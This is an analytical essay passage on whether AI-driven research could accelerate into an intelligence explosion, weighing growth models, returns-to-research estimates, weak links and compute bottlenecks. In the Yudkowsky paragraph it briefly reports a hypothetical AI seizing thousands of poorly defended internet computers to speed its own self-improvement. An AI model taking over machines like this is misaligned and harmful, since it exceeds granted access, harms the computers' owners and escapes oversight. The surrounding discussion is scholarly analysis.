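Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the threshold in percentages. Their test is how much the yearly gain in technology rises when the level of technology rises by 1% and every outside input stays fixed. If the gain rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls over time. If it rises by exactly 1%, as the bondholder's interest does, growth is exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, the growth rate increases over time. For the engineers running on their own chips, the figure is 2%, because a 1% faster chip makes the engineers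 work 1% faster and each doubling, starting from a faster chip, also adds 1% more speed. In the standard model, the result depends on how λ compares with β.

Human researchers may be among the inputs that the test holds fixed, so a loop that includes them can pass. Cunningham and colleagues also show that a loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its steps, so one weak step, such as Intel's physical experiments, can make the whole loop weak. They add the strengths of separate loops, and the total has to be above 1 to pass the test.

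They also attempted a version of the test on real AI, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more outside input. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. By that estimate, the feedback loop exists but is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, though they find signs that it has been getting stronger. They acknowledge that the figure is rough, and its use in answering Hanson's question about realistic systems depends on how well the engineers' reports measure productivity.

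### Bostrom's crossover

Bostrom took up the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a simpler equation. A system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by how good that effort is. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* writes the effort as a sum of two parts, one from the system and one from outside, such as a team of researchers. In symbols,

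dI/dt = (aI + h)/R,

where I is the system's intelligence, aI is its own contribution, h is the contribution of everyone else, and R is recalcitrance. As I grows, the first part overtakes the second. Bostrom calls the point at which the system becomes the main driver of its own improvement the crossover, and here it comes when aI equals h.

To check whether the explosion starts at the crossover, we can set a to 0.1 and h to 1, which puts the crossover at an intelligence of 10, and compare four kinds of recalcitrance, each with R equal to 1 at that point. The table gives the yearly growth rate when the AI supplies 9%, 50% and 91% of the effort.

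| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | I = 1 (AI share 9%) | I = 10 (crossover) | I = 100 (AI share 91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 1,100% | 20% | 1.1% |
| Stays constant | 110% | 20% | 11% |
| Falls with the square root | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Falls in proportion | 11% | 20% | 110% |

All four systems pass through the crossover at the same intelligence and the same speed. The first slows towards straight-line growth, which is the case that *Don't Fear the Reaper* uses against Bostrom. The second settles into steady exponential growth, which that paper accepts as an explosion, though it isn't one on the definition used here. The last system was accelerating long before the crossover, while people still did most of the work.

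Only in the third case does something happen at the crossover itself, where the growth rate stops falling and starts to rise. This is a coincidence of the numbers. If recalcitrance falls as I to the power q, the growth rate is proportional to (aI + h) × I^(q−1). A 1% rise in intelligence lifts the first factor by the AI's share of the effort, s, as a percentage, and changes the second by q − 1 per cent. So growth accelerates when

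s > 1 − q.

With the square root, q is 0.5 and acceleration begins when the AI supplies half the effort. If q were 0.7, it would begin at 30%. With constant recalcitrance, q is 0 and there is no acceleration even if the AI supplies all the effort. In this model, the crossover therefore marks only the point where the AI starts doing most of the work. The share the AI needs to supply for acceleration depends on recalcitrance, and is one half only when q is 0.5.

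People don't hold any of these systems back, because the equation adds their effort to the machine's. If everyone stopped working on the system at the crossover, its growth rate would fall from 20% to 10% in all four cases. The two systems whose recalcitrance falls would still accelerate, and the other two still wouldn't. If only people could do some step in the research, adding the two efforts would be the wrong model, and people could become a bottleneck.

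Another weakness of the equation, as *Don't Fear the Reaper* points out, is that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, so the equation alone cannot show whether recalcitrance is rising. The paper tries to settle that question for one ability, prediction. A predictor can improve its calculations until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. After that it needs more hardware and data, which, according to the paper, will become harder to get. These limits are real, but the argument does not show that they are close.

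### What outside effort can and cannot do

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a later, fuller treatment of the idea that acceleration starts at a threshold separate from both speed and autonomy. It borrows from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. The paper divides the boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, a small gain leads to larger ones in later rounds, and if it is below 1, the gain's effects die away.

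In Burtsev's basic model, outside effort multiplies the speed of the whole process but doesn't change this ratio. More researchers or more money can therefore produce very fast progress that isn't self-amplifying, and a loop can pass the threshold so gradually that nobody notices at first. The model also separates autonomy from the fraction of each potential gain that survives the testing and other work needed to build it into the next system. That fraction can be high with many people involved, if they check the AI's ideas quickly and well, and low in a highly autonomous laboratory whose results keep failing their tests.

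Yudkowsky thought that extra resources could do more than this. He imagined a slowly self-improving AI, whose current plans would take fifty years, seizing thousands of poorly defended computers on the internet. Every later improvement to its code would then take effect on far more hardware. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. The two accounts differ over whether extra computing power makes each improvement more useful for finding the next, or just makes all the research go faster. Burtsev assumes the second in his basic model. Settling which is right would take evidence about AI research itself.

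### Can one project outgrow the world?

Bostrom expected a single project to reach the crossover, perhaps quickly. The researcher Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on his book, doubted that this should be the default expectation. Suppose, in her example, that Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and that its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches. They would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also drove its employees to work, fed them and organised their thoughts, a 10% improvement in all these products might make them nearly 10% more productive. But it is hard to imagine a company whose products supply most of what its own work needs.

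She also noted that even very fast growth doesn't imply a crossover, since a huge project might keep trading with the rest of the world and benefit mainly from other people's inventions. She questioned how much a rush of outside effort speeds up progress. Public funding for renewable energy research rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, yet several measures of progress in the field continued in almost straight lines. As she made clear, this was a quick look at one technology, but it is a reason not to assume that more effort soon brings proportionally faster improvement.

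Hanson doubted that one project would outpace its competitors. The rest of the world is also trying to improve its software, and if better software helps everyone write better software, feedback gives no special advantage to one project. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the income from selling them. He compared people who imagine a lone superintelligent project to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and pictures a blacksmith building it alone.

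Hanson aimed this objection at the idea of one project taking over the world, and it is a strong objection to that. It is much weaker against an intelligence explosion, and he accepted that smarter machines might greatly increase economic growth. Whether effort counts as "outside" depends on where one draws the boundary. A rival's published method, for example, comes from outside the laboratory that uses it but from inside the AI industry.

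In Burtsev's model, whether an explosion occurs can depend on whether we consider one laboratory or both. Suppose there are two rival laboratories, and each gain at either one leads to later gains 0.6 times as large at home and another 0.6 times as large at the other. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, since 0.6 is below 1. Together, they produce 1.2 times as much gain in each round as in the last, so their progress accelerates. This can happen without either laboratory outgrowing the other, and both may still employ people.

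## Feedback against ideas that get harder to find

Better AI gets more research done, but earlier research has already used up the easier ideas. Whether progress accelerates depends on the balance between these two effects, which economists usually compare using Charles Jones's 1995 growth model.

### Growth with human researchers

Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work and the trouble of coordinating a large staff. If λ is 0.4, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.3 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

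growth rate = δL^λ / A^β.

If β is 0.6, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that the same staff can achieve by about a third.

Now let the staff grow at a rate n. The top of the fraction grows at λn, and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of technology. If technology grows too fast for the two to balance, the bottom outpaces the top and progress slows. If it grows too slowly, progress speeds up. In the long run it settles at

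growth rate = λn/β.

With λ at 0.4, β at 0.6 and a staff that grows by 3% a year, technology eventually grows by 2% a year. Doubling the staff once, or making everyone twice as productive, speeds up progress for a while but doesn't change that long-run rate. The staff has to keep growing to sustain it, and nothing in the equation makes the staff grow. Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because research raises technology within the model, but the long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

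Suppose hiring stops when technology is at 1 and growing at 100% a year. (Rates in these examples compound continuously, so a steady 100% would multiply technology by 2.7 every year.) With β still at 0.6, technology is 10 times higher after five years and growing at 25% a year. After 50 years it is about 300 times higher and growing at 3% a year. Technology never levels off, so in Jones's model the first premise of the reconstructed argument fails for a fixed research staff.

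### Growth with AI researchers

To put AI in the researchers' place, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* lets A stand for the efficiency of the AI, meaning how much research it does on a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, the supply of research labour is L = CA. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

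growth rate = δC^λ A^(λ−β).

If computing power is fixed, the growth rate rises with A when λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

Each time technology doubles, a laboratory needs 2^(1/r) times as much research labour to keep its growth rate steady. A laboratory staffed by people has to hire the extra researchers, but one staffed by AI gets twice as much labour from the doubling itself. The threshold is therefore r = 1, where the labour needed also doubles. If r is 1.5, the AI laboratory needs only 1.6 times as much labour and its growth speeds up, but if r is 0.67, it needs 2.8 times as much and its growth slows.

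The table compares four laboratories that all start at 1 with a growth rate of 100% a year. The strong loop has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and the other three have λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6.

| Year | Fixed human staff | Weak loop, fixed chips | Weak loop, chips growing at 50% a year | Strong loop, fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
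| 3 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The strong loop's growth rate reaches 500% after four years and becomes infinite in year 5. The weak loop on fixed chips reaches 32 in the same time, but its growth rate has halved. Neither loop involves people, so the difference comes entirely from λ and β.

The weak loop makes a large difference when somebody keeps adding chips. If computing power grows at a rate g, the rate of progress settles at λg/(β − λ), which is 2g with these numbers. If the AI's gains never fed back into research, the new chips would only run more copies of the same AI researcher, and the rate would settle at 0.67g. The loop therefore triples the effect of the outside driver. In general, it multiplies that effect by 1/(1 − r), so a loop with an r of 0.9 would multiply it by ten.

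So a loop needs an outside driver to sustain even exponential growth if r is below 1, but not if r is above 1. The two cases could be hard to tell apart at first. If a laboratory switched on a loop with r below 1 while its stock of chips was growing, its growth rate would climb from 0.67g towards 2g, which would look like the start of an explosion.

The letter r can also cause confusion, because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent on A rather than the ratio. That exponent is 1 + λ − β once AI does the research. The ratio and the exponent both have a threshold of 1, but their values are 1.5 and 1.2 for the strong loop, and 0.67 and 0.8 for the weak loop.

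### Estimates of the returns ratio

A software intelligence explosion is driven by better algorithms and training alone, with a fixed stock of computing power. We can estimate whether r is high enough for one before AI takes over the research. With human researchers, the growth rate of technology settles at r times the growth rate of the research staff, so dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort gives a rough value for r.

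In the United States from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assembled these data, put the ratio at 0.32. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted a fuller statistical model to the same data and got about 0.25. If AI research were like the American economy on average, a fully automated loop on fixed chips would slow down.

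But Erdil and colleagues don't trust these data much. Productivity and research effort rose together so steadily that 67 years of figures provide about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would. By the usual statistical standard, they couldn't rule out that research effort as Bloom's group measured it had no effect on productivity.

Estimates for software are higher. The developers of Stockfish, a chess program, test proposed changes and record how much each one improves the program's play. Erdil and colleagues converted these improvements into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests. They estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1.

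For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement, which it compared with the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, list the central estimates as 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of these is statistically significantly above 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess because it has the best data, while Eth and Davidson give more to computer vision because it relies on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI. One weakness of the vision figure is that it measures how much computing power it takes to train a system, whereas the equation L = CA concerns how much work a finished system does.

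Eth and Davidson therefore count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. They reason that efficiency figures leave out much of this progress, along with gains from fine-tuning and from tools built around a model, so their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would lack.

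*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) sets out a similar calculation step by step. Its r includes an extra factor for labour's share of the research input, because experiments also need computing power.

| Step | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
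| Add gains made after the main training run | 4 |
| Hold computing power for experiments fixed | 3 |
| Remove the easy gains that came with each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close enough to 1 that a change to any of these steps could reverse the conclusion. For example, the factor of 2 in the second row is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7 instead, the result is about 1.0.

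Davidson and Houlden give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress speeds up at about 60%. The 60% follows almost entirely from the range they chose, because they spread the probability evenly over it on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of the probability above r = 1. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) give two further estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They got a central estimate of about 1.9 when they measured research effort on language models by counting papers, but a ratio of about 0.96 when they used the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead. The choice of effort measure is therefore enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

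| Source | What improved | Measure of research effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | – |
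| Eth and Davidson | AI software on fixed chips | Judgement, from several fields | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software on fixed chips | Judgement, starting from vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

These aren't six independent results, since the judgements in the last two rows lean on the vision estimate above them.

Ho and Whitfill explain why both ways of measuring effort are unsatisfactory. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe much to computer vision research, and counting one company's staff misses what the company learns from universities. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at companies, so including it would raise r. But a fixed supply of computing power for experiments might divide all of their estimates of r by three, putting them all below 1. The size of that effect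 is unsettled, and Whitfill and Wu got divergent answers from two versions of their model.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation holds under conditions so different from those it was written for. Jones wrote it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but an automated laboratory might multiply its effort a thousandfold in a few years. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes.

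### Fast progress without an explosion

A loop can also be very fast without accelerating. Eth and Davidson imagine that software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times better in the first year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

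Davidson and Houlden expect a large jump in the pace of software progress before r matters. They suppose that an AI company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Drawing on surveys of AI researchers, they guess that this would make software progress about 8 times as fast as it has been recently, with a range from 2 to 32. The value of r then determines whether the new pace rises or falls.

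Their r also falls as software improves, and reaches zero at the limit of possible improvement. They put that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can do all the research, partly because they expect such an AI to need far more computation to learn than a person does. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, when software is about 46 times better than at the start, and progress then slows.

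Across the full range of assumptions, they estimate a 60% chance that the process compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. Much of that compression comes from the initial jump, so the 60% is not an estimate of the chance of a long acceleration.

### Efficiency and capability

Setting L equal to CA means that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

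His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. A 1% rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. A third number, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. A software intelligence explosion then has to pass two tests:

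efficiency returns = λη/β > 1, and capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks left to people eventually limit progress. Capability gains alone are not enough either, because if AI learns to do more kinds of task but gets no more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without them, the AI workforce stays the same size. The loop therefore still needs the driver that Jones identified, a growing population of researchers, but AI progress now supplies it.

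In this model, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the number of human researchers stays fixed. Progress still accelerates if both returns are above 1. This is a counterexample to the claim that an explosion requires AI to be causally independent of human work. The model leaves out the computing power that a laboratory needs for experiments and training new systems, so it can't show that an explosion would happen in practice.

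Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. After excluding the part of the trend that came from greater computing power, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22.

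To estimate the returns for efficiency, he compares how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling with how quickly laboratories have been hiring. He gets 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. This figure combines four estimates of efficiency progress, only one of which is based on running finished models, as the theory requires. That estimate alone would give 1.36, but it covers a short period and a small set of models.

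Both tests succeed in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. This matters because AI companies' reports of how much work their models can take over are mainly evidence about capability rather than efficiency. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both tests succeed, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

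### The fishing pond

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that writers who predict an intelligence explosion have underestimated how much harder research gets. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but according to Bloom and colleagues, the productivity of research on chips fell eighteenfold.

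Ideas would get harder to find for an AI too, because the difficulty is, in Thorstad's words, "a feature of problems, not agents". He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

He is right that the problems don't get easier just because an AI works on them, but Jones's equation already includes this difficulty as β, and an explosion can happen with β well above zero. The effect of research labour also compounds. In the strong loop, ten doublings of capability make ideas 16 times harder to find but multiply the effect of research labour by 64, so the growth rate ends up four times higher.

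But the chip example shows that a field can have a returns ratio, r, far above 1 even while its research productivity falls rapidly. If research productivity fell eighteenfold while progress stayed steady, research effort must have risen eighteenfold in 43 years, or by about 6.7% a year. That steady progress was a doubling every two years, or growth of about 35% a year. Dividing the second growth rate by the first gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for computing hardware, between 5 and 7, though they think these may be too high because factories also improved through practice and larger scale. Much of the spending also went on equipment and experiments, so extra researchers alone would have achieved less.

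Thorstad has a better argument against extrapolation. Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The same objection applies, to a lesser degree, to estimates of r based on a decade or so of progress in computer vision. Those estimates cover only one period, and r must fall eventually. Davidson and Houlden include this eventual fall in their model, so they and Thorstad disagree mainly about how soon it will happen.

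### If machine design is like chess

Another objection is that exponential growth in computing power may bring only linear gains in ability. The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing in January 2018 for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, used the example of Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially.

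Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like this. A machine's skill as a designer would then rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I, so that

dI/dt = k log I.

Intelligence would grow roughly like T log T, where T is time, so its growth would be barely faster than linear. If it starts at 2.7 and is gaining 1 a year, it reaches 1,000 after about 176 years, compared with 997 years at a steady gain of 1 a year. Growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling. Felten found this kind of diminishing return very plausible, though he didn't claim to know that it applies, and concluded that people who believe in an explosion have to show why it doesn't.

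Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He says that anyone who does must explain what they mean by intelligence, and why more of it should bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI.

These arguments show that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably", but they are weaker against the efficiency model, which doesn't need a scale of intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the labour even if each one is no more intelligent. Erdil and colleagues treat every 100 Elo points for the chess engine Stockfish as equivalent to a doubling of computing power, so a rating that rises in a straight line corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency.

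The result also depends on where the logarithm enters. If each doubling of efficiency adds only one fixed step of intelligence, intelligence still grows faster each year in the strong loop, because efficiency doubles 1.6 times in the first year, 2.1 times in the second, 2.9 in the third and 5 in the fourth. Felten's equation prevents this acceleration by making research itself depend on the logarithm. That would be right if extra copies of an AI were useless and only its intelligence counted.

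The truth probably lies somewhere between those extremes. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. They add that measuring intelligence directly could raise or lower the estimates of r. It could raise them because smarter researchers might contribute far more than extra ones, or lower them because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than computing efficiency.

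## Human work and computing power as limits on the loop

Suppose a research project has 100 steps, each of which takes a person one day. If AI does 95 of them instantly and people still do the other five, the project takes five days instead of 100, so research runs 20 times as fast. Making the AI better at its 95 steps cannot speed up the project further, because those steps already take no time. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. AI that did its steps 100 times as fast as people, rather than instantly, would still achieve most of this speedup, making the project run 16.8 times as fast.

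The 20-fold limit applies to the speed of research, so it doesn't show that any remaining human input forces technology to plateau. A laboratory stuck at 20 times the old speed still does a century of research every five years. In the earlier example of a fixed human staff whose ideas become harder to find, a century of work makes technology about 950 times better, and further work can improve it without limit.

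The speed limit also rises as AI takes over more steps. It is 20 times the speed of people working alone when people do 5% of the work, 100 times when they do 1%, and 1,000 times when they do 0.1%. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find. The table shows the growth rate of technology as a multiple of what people alone could manage at the start, if each doubling of technology makes the next ideas 1.5 times as hard to find.

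| Doublings of technology so far | Human share stays at 5% | Human share falls by a third per doubling | Human share halves per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 20 | 36 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 20 | 47 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 20 | 63 |

If people keep doing 5% of the steps, progress slows but never stops. If their share halves with each doubling, growth accelerates, even though the share is still 0.3% after four doublings and never reaches zero. Tadepalli's capability test is a more general version of this comparison between how fast automation and difficulty increase. In the table, AI does its own steps instantly, so the table doesn't cover his efficiency test.

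The human share of the work might stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents might help with only some parts of research, for example because of a "lack of taste". People may also choose to keep doing some steps themselves. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because we are uncertain whether AI systems share human aims. If oversight always took up 1% of the work, research could accelerate to 100 times its earlier speed, but would then slow down as ideas became harder to find. Hiring more reviewers would raise the limit if they could work in parallel, but not if each had to wait for the previous one to finish.

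### How easily one input replaces another

In the example, nothing can replace the human steps. In practice, a laboratory short of one input can often use more of another, and economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories respond by using 2% more of it per researcher, σ is 2. Two inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The σ in Tadepalli's model is the same measure applied to research tasks.

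The usual formula combines a scarce input K and an abundant input L into one quantity of research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ (gamma) is the weight on the scarce input. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table fixes K at 1, gives both inputs equal weight, and shows how much research effort results from more and more of L.

| σ | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 10,000 | Limit as L grows forever |
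|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

Whenever σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually sets a limit, but how high that limit is depends heavily on σ. At 0.9, a laboratory could raise its research effort hundreds of times over before reaching it. If K and L stand for the speeds at which people and AI work, the project with 100 steps belongs in the row for 0.5. Its limit is 20 instead of 2 because the human steps have a weight of 5% instead of 50%.

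### Weak links

When σ is below 1, a process has weak links, steps that limit the whole process no matter how well the others go. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of recursive self-improvement to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that models automation this way. In the model, machines take over one task after another, and growth comes to depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

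They show that steady automation can produce steady growth. Suppose that machines take over a tenth of the remaining human research tasks every year, at a rate that doesn't depend on how good AI has become. The human share of tasks falls towards zero, but if the remaining human tasks limit research, effort grows by only about 10% a year. In Jones's growth model, that has the same effect as hiring 10% more researchers every year. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, technology settles at growth of about 7% a year. Steady automation therefore works as an outside driving force. For growth to keep accelerating, better AI has to speed up the automation, as it does in the last column of the first table.

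Charles Jones thinks weak links will delay the large gains. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Weak links can also sharply limit the gains. For example, software makes up about 2% of economic output, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and everything else is 0.5, infinite software would make us only about 2% richer.

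History suggests that after a task is automated, it keeps improving faster than it did when people performed it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that within individual tasks in the American economy, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Over 50 years, that gap compounds to more than a factor of four. In their account, automation has helped mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Their figures are preliminary.

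This evidence concerns whole economies, but an AI laboratory depends on far fewer kinds of work. It can find better algorithms without faster house-building or better restaurants. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research for algorithmic progress to accelerate. Weak links elsewhere in the economy could hold growth to a few per cent a year during an intelligence explosion inside a few companies.

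Software progress can also have bottlenecks that don't involve people. Cunningham and colleagues imagine training that depends on two necessary processes, each using half the total computing power. If AI makes only one of them more efficient, the total can at best halve, even if that process comes to need almost no computing power. Some processes are also near their own limits. For example, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip might already use 50% of its capacity, in which case they can at most become twice as efficient. The researchers call the result a "growth spurt": progress accelerates while AI improves the easy part, then slows until AI can improve the hard part as well. AI will probably help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with new model designs.

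### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power, and an automated laboratory would have to do the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on the growth of computing power among the frictions that could slow software progress. Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of models it released (cited by Cunningham and colleagues).

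Whitfill and Wu ask whether this would stop a software intelligence explosion. They suppose someone builds an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Research labour is then the number of people plus the number of AI copies that the available chips can run. In this model, people can stay in the laboratory indefinitely without slowing research down, because a copy can do anything they do. If the supply of computing power for experiments is fixed, whether the extra labour helps depends on σ, with experimental computing power and research labour now as the two inputs.

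| Computing power and labour | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| On the border (σ = 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

The first condition, that r must be above 1, is the same as in the efficiency model. The second is harder to meet. The strong loop from earlier, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, still meets it if computing power has a weight of a quarter, because three quarters of 0.6 is 0.45, which is still above β. It fails if the weight is a half. The third condition requires ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible and note that if it were true, a human staff of constant size could produce an explosion without any AI researchers.

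These conditions describe only the loop's long-run behaviour. If σ is a little below 1, labour can account for most of the progress at first, and computing power becomes the limit only gradually. The loop could then accelerate for some time before slowing.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. The companies responded by using a lot more of it per employee, which suggests that the two inputs are substitutes. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

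The second version of the model measures computing power by the number of experiments it can run at nearly the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and large experiments are perfect complements.

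So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, if σ is zero, extra labour without extra experiments doesn't make algorithms improve any faster. The algorithms still improve, because a fixed number of experiments provides a fixed amount of research effort. Whitfill and Wu therefore overstate the effect when they write that extra labour alone would result in zero growth in the quality of algorithms.

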